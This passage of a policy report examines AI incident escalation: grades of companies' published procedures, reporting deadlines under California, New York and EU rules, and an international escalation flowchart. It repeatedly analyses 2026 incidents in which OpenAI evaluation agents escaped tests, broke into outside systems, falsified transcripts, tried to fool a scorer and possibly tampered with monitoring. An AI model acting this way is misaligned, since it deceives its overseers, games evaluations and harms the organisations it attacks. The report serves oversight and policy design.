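The criterion for escalation asks for a detailed description of what the company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information. It makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. Its weight is therefore

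0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0156, or about 1.6% of the overall score.

If Google DeepMind had published a perfect incident procedure, its overall score would have risen only from 20% to about 22%. The individual score for incident response is therefore a better measure of such procedures. The table below includes it, along with the score for a "speak-up culture", which requires clear whistleblowing procedures.

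| Company | Escalation procedures | Speak-up culture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% | 34% |
| G42 | 50% | 90% | 24% |
| xAI | 50% | 75% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 11% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 75% | 18% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 8% |

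SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues report that the first version of Anthropic's policy had a more detailed escalation procedure, which would have earned a higher score on that criterion.

NVIDIA has the highest score for escalation, 75%, based on two short passages. In the first, NVIDIA writes that "robust protocols" for managing incidents, including ways for developers and authorities to share information, can shorten the time a hazard lasts. It adds that a developer can reduce access to a misused model, restore a previous version or withdraw the model. Regular drills test the emergency plans. In the second, NVIDIA describes using its security bulletin to warn other developers of severe hazards.

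The drills deserve credit, because a plan nobody has practised may fail the first time it is needed. But the passages don't specify who decides to withdraw a model, how quickly anyone must respond or which events count as an incident, and much of the text describes what "can" be done. The 75% score seems generous, because the graders say they give less credit for discretionary language, and they marked xAI down for making every step in its procedure optional.

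A more basic reason not to treat NVIDIA as the leader is that it was not developing frontier models at the time, according to its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025). Its procedure earned the best grade, but NVIDIA did not have to apply it to the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

For its November 2025 indicator on incident reporting, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gathered the companies' public commitments and printed their answers to a survey. It found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

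In its survey answer, OpenAI said it had formal incident plans, including protocols specific to AI safety, with "escalation thresholds and mechanisms", response leads and on-call rotations. It said its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams worked closely together. It also said it could quickly restore an earlier version of a model anywhere in the world, and cited its withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update as evidence.

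This is consistent with the Institute's finding of no reporting framework, since a company can have a good plan for its own staff but no public rule about telling the authorities. The Institute also found no commitment by OpenAI to notify a government if a model crossed a danger threshold. Google DeepMind had one, but the company only "aims" to share information, and only about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

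The most specific answer came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. It claimed to have a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster and a tested ability to restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, and to have run at least one full live drill in the past year. These are the company's own statements, but an auditor could check each of them by asking for the roster or the record of the drill, whereas it would be much harder to check whether OpenAI's teams maintain "close coordination".

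Both of the main entries have changed slightly since then. In May 2026, OpenAI published the outline of its incident plan, which includes considering whether it must report an incident to anyone outside the company. Google DeepMind added its sentence on escalation in April and kept the wording about what it aims to share. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), dated July, still urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

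The same index recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group and evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. The recommendations came in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, in which most of the agents ran on an internal model.

### Can a grade predict a response?

OpenAI's 2025 answer may well have been accurate. The June 27 alert reached on-call staff, who advised that the evaluation could continue. A grader could correctly have given OpenAI full marks for its on-call rotation without learning anything about that decision.

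OpenAI's claim to have escalation thresholds is more doubtful. In August 2026, nine months after it told the Institute that it had them, OpenAI was still developing severity-based triggers for misaligned agents. It may have had thresholds for other kinds of incident, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Its survey answer gave no examples, so outsiders could not have noticed that a message board shared by agents might not meet any of the thresholds.

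OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published in April 2025, also listed "unclear escalation paths" among the risks to which the company paid particular attention, but acknowledging the risk doesn't help a responder decide whether to stop a run.

Companies with higher grades did not clearly have fewer incidents. Anthropic scored 50% for escalation, OpenAI 25%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%, and all four later confirmed incidents during outside tests. The grades shouldn't reassure anyone, but four companies are too few to show that the grades are useless, especially since a company that searches its logs more carefully will find more incidents.

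Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade whether a company has published a commitment, so they can't tell whether the process is well designed or followed. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. A company with strong internal practices could also score badly because it publishes little about them.

Records of how a company performed would be much better evidence than its published promises. Suppose two companies both promise to answer severe alerts at any hour. The first held ten unannounced night drills last year, and its staff stopped the test run within 20 minutes in nine of them, while the second held no drills. Both would get the same grade for their promise, but the first company's drill results would give outsiders a reason to believe it. An auditor could go further by choosing real alerts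 at random and checking when somebody answered each one, who decided what to do and what happened to the run.

### The case for publishing anyway

A published procedure can give outsiders something to compare with the record afterwards, even if it doesn't predict how well staff will respond. OpenAI's August 2026 rule gives staff 30 minutes to check a severe alert before pausing the activity. If a similar alert comes in next year and the run continues for five and a half hours, as it did on July 19, anyone who sees the timeline will know that OpenAI broke its own rule. Critics could already call the July response slow, but OpenAI had not published a deadline at that time.

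Publication also lets companies learn from each other. According to Stelling and colleagues, the typical company trails the best published practice most in governance. The median governance score is 20%, while a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 75%. A company can copy a rival's rule about who may stop a run without a scientific breakthrough.

The main objection is that precise promises are risky. It is easier to show that a company missed a published 30-minute deadline than that it failed to respond "as appropriate." Fines for breaking a published framework may give lawyers another reason to remove every number. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but argue that this exposure is the accountability the frameworks are supposed to provide. They also note that it is legally unclear what would count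 as a violation in California. Voluntary publication will probably keep rewarding vagueness unless regulators require certain details from every developer.

Companies have good reason to keep their detection rules private and show them only to auditors. If a company published exactly what sets off its monitors, attackers could work around them, and so perhaps could a model that had read the document in training. This concern doesn't apply to deadlines, decision rights or the number of drills, which would be of little use to an attacker.

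### Reporting past a manager

A published procedure may also help the company's own staff, who can see breaches that outsiders can't. Under most incident procedures, a concern goes up through the people responsible for the work. If those people are the problem, because they want to meet a deadline or have already dismissed the warning, an employee needs another route.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. If the report concerned the officer's conduct, staff could send it to one or more board members instead.

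The option to report to the board is essential to this design. Suppose a researcher believes that the officer approved a training run without the safeguards that the policy requires. If the researcher reported this to the officer, the officer would have to investigate their own decision, and anonymity might not help much if only three people knew about the missing safeguards. A board member has the authority to question the officer and is not involved in running the training. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its speak-up culture, tied with G42 for the highest score.

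Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would forbid developers from lying about whether they comply with their frameworks and from punishing employees who raise concerns about violations. Legal protection would be stronger than a company's promise, because the company can rewrite its promise.

Protection may depend on who is reporting. In its survey on staff protections, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Anthropic to answer for current full-time employees and let the company explain any differences for other groups. Contractors and outside evaluators may therefore have weaker protection than the survey answers suggest, although they are sometimes the first to see a problem. In the 2026 tests that Irregular hosted, its staff could have seen network traffic that Anthropic's employees might never have looked at.

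Noncompliance reporting is narrower than escalation because it deals with rule violations, and many early signals don't involve a broken rule. The OpenAI team that noticed agents leaving notes for each other in May had reason to alert safety researchers to the model's strange behaviour even if every employee had followed the rules. Similarly, the reviewers who wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account disagreed with a judgement that the company's policy allowed its leaders to make.

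More precise incident rules would make the reporting channel more useful. On June 27, an engineer who disagreed with the advice to let the evaluation continue could have argued that the advice was unwise, but it broke no rule that OpenAI had published. Under a rule like OpenAI's August one, the engineer could report a specific breach. But a confidential investigation might take weeks, so the engineer would also need, that night, a way to page someone outside the team with the authority to stop the run.

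## Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the European Union

After staff have stopped a dangerous run, the company may still have to report it to a government. Laws in California and New York and a European Union code set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. These deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition, and much of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026 probably doesn't meet the one that California and New York share.

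### Which rules are binding, and since when

California's governor approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026 (the law firm Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report incidents, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation.

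New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the 2026 incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed copying California's 15-day deadline and requiring reports only of confirmed incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators got her to accept a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

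The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2025 as the start of these obligations and August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing them. One way to comply is to follow the Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance by other means. The reporting deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days come from the Code, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

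| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding since January 1, 2026 | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
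| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
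| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists the deadlines as 2, 10 and 15 days. These are easy to confuse with the Code's deadlines, but Article 73 has no five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

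### What counts as an incident

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, uses the same definition as California. Under both laws, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
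- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

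The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. If a chatbot user appeared to be planning a shooting, the developer wouldn't have to report it under this rule, even if the danger was imminent, unless the case also met one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident.

The EU defines a serious incident using a different list of harms. Under the AI Act, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), who tested escalation criteria against ten incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, read all four categories as requiring harm to have occurred, with a partial exception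 for fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

The answers below are based on an analysis of the wording, and a court or regulator could reach different ones. They are also based on the assumption that OpenAI's models exceeded the computing thresholds. That is likely for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the research model of about the same scale, but harder to judge for the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal.

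Two of the four kinds of incident in California's definition, theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model, require physical injury. Nobody has reported that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone, so it would not qualify as either. Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents is also disputed. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because the models were working on a task that OpenAI had given them.

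The attack probably wasn't harm from a catastrophic risk either. It fits the kind of conduct the law describes, because it was a cyberattack and no human was directing the agents, but no public account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. The law reads more naturally as requiring harm on the scale in its definition of catastrophic risk, though a lawyer might argue that any harm counts once such a risk has started to materialise.

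That leaves deception, which is the most likely basis for a report. It has several elements, and the evidence is mixed:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Agents falsified parts of some transcripts and set out to fool the test's scorer. Breaking into Artifactory through a software flaw is weaker evidence, because an agent can get past a control without deceiving anyone.
- **To subvert controls or monitoring.** OpenAI denies that the tampering it observed reached its monitors' logs, but the law covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring, which could include a failed attempt. The alterations were minor, so the agents may only have been experimenting.
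- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI didn't design it to find out whether models would deceive the company, so the exception probably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately reduced the models' refusals to see everything they could do.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Agents that can break into another company's production systems could plausibly do far more damage elsewhere. But the law doesn't define "materially increased", and the deception itself has to demonstrate the increase, so a successful hack may not be enough.

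If the deception made the attack reportable, it is also unclear when the 15 days began. If they began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the report was due on August 4. But OpenAI may have learned of the altered transcripts only later, since the outside investigators worked between July 29 and August 16.

The EU Code fits the attack much better because it explicitly includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, covers a model's entire life, including development, and has no exception for evaluations. If OpenAI complies with the Act by following the Code, it probably had to send an initial report within five days of July 20. That deadline, July 25, fell eight days before the Commission could enforce the rules.

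The Code gives priority to the Act's definitions, so OpenAI could argue that a breach without one of the harms listed in the Act isn't a serious incident. It could also argue that the Code doesn't cover a research model it never meant to release, though that argument is harder to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a public product.

The Code might have required a report before the attack. The five-day category isn't limited to breaches of other companies' systems, so it could cover the agents' takeover of Artifactory, which responders discovered on July 5. If this takeover was a serious breach and OpenAI knew or reasonably suspected that its model was involved, the report was due on July 10, the day before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A regulator would have had little time to act on it, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had to ask before the deadline what the agents were doing.

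### Was the Medicare breach reportable?

The Medicare breach was almost certainly not reportable in California. It caused no known injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The agent got past the Australian government's controls, but OpenAI has published no evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI itself, so the evaluation exception makes no difference. New York's law would probably have led to the same result. Because OpenAI never released the model, that law would have applied only if the model had been developed or run at least partly in New York.

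The breach was probably reportable within five days under the Code, because the agent ran commands on a government server and took internal files and credentials. OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't serious, because it affected a statistics website and there was no sign of access to medical records. The Code's deadlines don't depend on where the victim is, but the Code implements European law, so it is unclear whether an attack on an Australian server counts.

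| Rule | Hugging Face: OpenAI made the link on July 20 | Medicare: OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Unclear; due August 4 at the earliest if reportable | Almost certainly not reportable; otherwise due August 27 |
| New York, if its law had been in force | Unclear; due July 23 if the link was enough for a reasonable belief | Probably not reportable; otherwise due August 15 |
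| EU Code | Probably reportable; due July 25 | Probably reportable; due August 17 |

A report to the European AI Office on August 17 would have come more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But none of these reporting rules requires a developer to tell the victim. California can pass reports to its own agencies and the federal government, and New York can pass them to other government bodies, but neither has to. Services Australia would have heard about the incident only if OpenAI or the AI Office had chosen to contact it.

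Nothing public indicates that OpenAI filed a report on either incident under any of these rules. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 1, 2027, and New York's from 2028. A total might show whether California had received any reports, but it wouldn't identify the companies.

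California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The article doesn't mention a missed incident report. Bonta may have concluded that the attack wasn't reportable, or OpenAI may have reported it on time, so the lawsuit doesn't settle whether the attack had to be reported.

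### What a deadline demands inside a company

All three deadlines depend on what the company knows, but the texts don't specify whose knowledge counts. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of the July response did not. If a regulator counts an on-call engineer's knowledge as the company's, a deadline could pass before the legal department hears of the incident. The developer therefore needs a dated record of who first saw the signal, what they understood at the time, and whom they told and when. If staff decide that an event isn't reportable, the record should give their reasons, because a later discovery may make it reportable.

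The company also has to judge severity before it has all the facts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, so a developer can't put off the deadline by keeping its investigation open. The Code similarly covers cases where a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. California's reporting period starts at discovery, which gives a developer that investigates slowly more time to report.

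The internal severity level doesn't determine whether the law requires a report. An agent's entry into another organisation's server is level 1 in the grid at the start of this report, but California may not require a report of it. The law could also require a report of an incident with a lower level, such as a model deceiving its developer's monitors without doing any damage. Responders should record the facts the legal definitions depend on, such as whether anyone was hurt, whether the model entered an outside system and whether it tried to mislead its monitors. A lawyer can then compare those facts with each law.

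That lawyer has to be on call. If staff find an incident at 11 p.m. on a Friday, New York's deadline expires at 11 p.m. on Monday, after only one working day. The Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure could expire before the weekend ends. New York also requires large developers to register three contacts for government inquiries. Those contacts would help officials reach a developer such as OpenAI, but the developer still needs its own list of whom to call at each authority.

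A draft notice saves time because much of its content is predictable. California and New York require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Code's initial report must also cover the victim and the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends that the authorities take.

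OpenAI could have filled in most of this for the Hugging Face incident on July 25. It knew the victim, the models, the rough dates and which systems it had shut down. It could have listed the number of agents involved as unknown, since the Code lets developers note missing information. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the cause is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York also accept amended reports.

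Developers cannot report an incident properly if the evidence has disappeared. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that early information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer recognises an incident, so the developer has to keep records beforehand. The Code requires developers to keep these records for at least five years. For high-risk systems, Article 73 forbids investigators from altering the system in a way that could hide the cause until they have told the authorities. Developers of general-purpose models would do well to follow the same rule by saving a copy of a dangerous model before retraining it. They could still stop the model immediately.

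### The Code's duties on responsibility and resources

California and New York require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but let the developers decide who does this work. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk, including assigning members of executive management to support and monitor the company's safety processes. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, must assure the board or another independent body that those processes are adequate.

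Management must also oversee how staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge are allocated to the people responsible. A separate commitment requires resources for incident reporting that suit the severity of the incident and the extent of the model's involvement. Searching old logs for incidents, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, takes a lot of computing power. Access to information may matter even more, since the leaders of OpenAI's July response lacked a crucial fact despite having authority.

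The Code doesn't set a minimum number of responders or require anyone to be on duty overnight, so a developer could appoint a responsible executive with a large budget and still have nobody to answer an alert at night. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture would be easier to check. They include anonymous surveys showing that staff know how to raise concerns and records showing that the company acts on those concerns.

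Signatories must also look for incidents beyond their own logs, including in police reports, the press and social media. They must tell users and other outsiders about any direct channel for reporting an incident. Someone who receives strange traffic from an agent could use such a channel if they can work out which company's model the agent runs on.

### How broad should the trigger be?

New York originally passed a much broader definition of a safety incident, but legislators replaced it with California's before it took effect. The original covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The National Law Review also lists a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face attack would have fitted the original definition far better than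 the current one, and the Medicare breach might have too.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 similar tests and had to report every such run would send the government about 8,200 reports, and officials could easily miss the serious ones. Unsanctioned actions are probably less common in most tests than in that exercise, which gave some very capable models open internet access, but even a hundredth of that rate would produce 82 reports.

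A broad duty could also make companies less open. If a company might have to report every odd observation to a regulator that can fine it, lawyers may discourage staff from writing things down or sharing them with other developers. To reduce this fear, the Code states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

By contrast, Gomez and colleagues want certain events, including theft of model weights and loss of developer control, to require escalation whether or not harm has followed. They argue that a developer may see a model help with a biological weapon but never learn whether anyone was hurt, because the harm happens elsewhere. If the law required confirmed harm, the developer would have no duty to pass on the warning, even though no other organisation had seen it. As a precedent, they cite the requirement that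 countries notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

California's definition is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They quote a version in which stolen weights count if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that this wording comes from the law's whistleblower section. Under the reporting section, property damage from stolen weights counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale. The whistleblower section protects certain safety staff who warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so an employee may have legal protection for disclosing something the company doesn't have to report.

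Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that triggers can be too broad. Some harms, such as chatbots worsening users' mental health, happen all the time, so a trigger that covers them would always be active and make escalation meaningless. They suggest reporting when the rate of harm rises unusually, as banks do with fraud losses, and grouping incidents with the same cause. They tested their criteria on only ten incidents, which other assessors might have judged differently, but grouping would clearly reduce the number of reports. The Code already allows grouping for similar incidents that occur close together. OpenAI could have used a few reports to cover many of the more than 100 organisations it notified.

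California's rule would be better if it kept the current definition and also covered a model entering an outside organisation's system without permission, even if nobody is injured. This would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, and it would be much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk". It wouldn't cover the message board in May, which was still an internal matter. Large developers already have to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and those summaries could include a pattern like that.

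Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would help developers find breaches sooner, but the request, as quoted, covers only monitoring. Unless the legislature also made such conduct reportable, a developer could still wait weeks to tell anyone.

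## Emergency response beyond the company

If someone steals a model's weights and runs a copy abroad, the developer can't switch that copy off. The developer's government may have no authority over the machines, and the government that does may not know the copy exists. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that countries need to coordinate when no authority can, on its own, observe the whole incident, work out who is responsible and contain it. They cite Nguyen's 2025 scale, on which an incident is contained and recoverable, an emergency needs immediate national or international action, and a crisis does large-scale harm, often across borders or industries.

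A developer may need outside help long before a crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI could not replace Hugging Face's stolen credentials itself, and it learned only from Irregular that its models had escaped from Irregular's tests.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May 2026 brief that people often confuse three different tasks.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
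|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who | Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings | The developer notifies an authority, usually because a law requires it | The developer leads, with help from outside specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

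The brief's most useful point for governments is that an institution can receive incident reports without being able to act on them. The Forum wants institutions to add staff and procedures at the same pace as reporting duties, in proportion to the incidents they expect. Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach supports this advice.

The Forum also runs its own channel for sharing information about flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, and they may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements, but it gives no examples.

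All four developers that confirmed incidents in tests involving Irregular belong to this group. OpenAI learned of its models' escape six days after Anthropic found the first signs of its own incidents, and a message through the Forum's channel could have prevented most of that delay. The agreement covers offensive hacking and model autonomy, so it seems to apply to a model that escapes a test and attacks a real company.

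The Forum is an industry body whose members are among the companies that have to report incidents. It recommends narrow definitions of a reportable incident, deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, and rules that stop voluntary sharing from triggering a duty to report. All three would lighten its members' obligations. Narrow definitions help officials notice the serious reports, but the case for longer deadlines is weaker where the rules accept a short first notice, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

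Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting because, before any harm occurs, usually only the developer can see the danger, and the developer has the least incentive to report it. The Forum prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels, where companies may speak more freely. Which approach works better depends on whether companies would volunteer embarrassing cases. OpenAI's 29-day silence about the Medicare breach is evidence that they may not.

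### Eight criteria in order

Gomez and colleagues' proposed framework is a flowchart with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means that no international action is needed. A country may still have to deal with a discarded incident on its own.

| Step | Question | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
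| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If no, discard. If unclear, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue, because the framework excludes no field of use |
| 3 | Does an immediate trigger apply? | If yes, escalate |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | If yes, add up the harm from the related incidents |
| 5a | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | If no, go to step 6 |
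| 5b | Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If yes, escalate |
| 6 | Does the incident's spread call for international coordination? | If yes, escalate. Some milder cases get an alert |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | If yes, escalate |
| 8 | Was this a near miss that would have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | If yes, alert. If no, discard |

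Step 3 doesn't wait for confirmed harm. An assessor escalates immediately in any of these situations:

- A model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

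The team chose these triggers because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm that follows. Assessors could interpret the word "confirmed" in the third trigger differently. A strict assessor could have escalated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI missed a leftover checkpoint when it shut down the research model's family, while a lenient one would reply that OpenAI could stop every copy it knew about.

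Step 4 is meant to catch incidents that look minor separately. Two incidents count as related if they share a cause and happen within about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for a similar kind of use or 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. OpenAI agents running on different models entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face's servers 22 days apart. An assessor could have grouped these incidents as the same behaviour, found harm in two countries and escalated at step 6. But nobody could have made the connection before August, when OpenAI documented the Medicare breach.

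Step 6 escalates any confirmed harm in two countries, however mild. A chatbot's minor errors in France and Spain could qualify if an assessor groups them together. Step 5b escalates any severe harm, even if one country could handle it alone, which conflicts with the team's view that such an incident is a domestic matter.

For step 7, Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the irreversible share of the change an incident causes, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). Assessors estimate *D* separately for four tasks: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring institutions and public trust. If someone plants false information in training data, for example, a developer may be able to block the source quickly but have to retrain the whole model to remove the effects. If control is permanently lost, *D* is automatically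 1 for both restoration tasks.

Early reports rarely establish the value of *D*, so the first assessment uses the highest value that fits the evidence. This caution makes sense because an assessor can downgrade an incident later but can't recover lost time. However, the flowchart has no minimum value of *D* and tests only whether any of the harm is irreversible. The exposure of stolen data can't be undone, so nearly every data theft would pass that test. The decision then depends on whether the consequences reach other countries.

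### The Moltbook exposure, step by step

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz took less than three minutes to get into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They found about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million tokens that could let an outsider take over agents' accounts. Some of those agents had permission to use financial accounts. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

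Gomez and colleagues took the case through the flowchart as follows:

1. **AI as a cause:** yes, with low to medium confidence, because this was also an ordinary database failure.
2. **Scope:** in scope.
3. **Immediate trigger:** none.
4. **Pattern:** no earlier related incident.
5. **Harm and severity:** harm to privacy and finances, but only at level 2 or 3, because Moltbook closed the hole before any known exploitation.
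6. **Spread:** no need for international coordination.
7. **Irreversible harm abroad:** none.
8. **Near miss:** yes. An attacker could have caused level 4 or 5 harm, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness.

The outcome was an alert, which seems sensible because other platforms needed to check their databases, but Moltbook didn't need a government's help to secure its own database. If someone had used the tokens to move money, the case would have escalated at step 5b.

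The answer at step 6 is harder to defend. The team had already counted the exposure as harm to privacy, and the 35,000 email addresses probably belonged to people in more than one country. Under a literal reading, that is confirmed harm in two countries, so the case should have escalated. The assessors presumably meant that nobody had misused the data, but the rule doesn't require misuse.

Even that is uncertain. Only Moltbook has the access logs that could show whether someone else got in before Wiz did.

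### How the framework classified ten incidents

The reasons in this table come from the team's step-by-step record of each case.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries |
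| Moltbook exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots from several companies contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border spread and irreversible harm |
| An agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Warning of worse behaviour |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
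| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI | Escalate | Level 4–5 harm in total |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4–5 harm |

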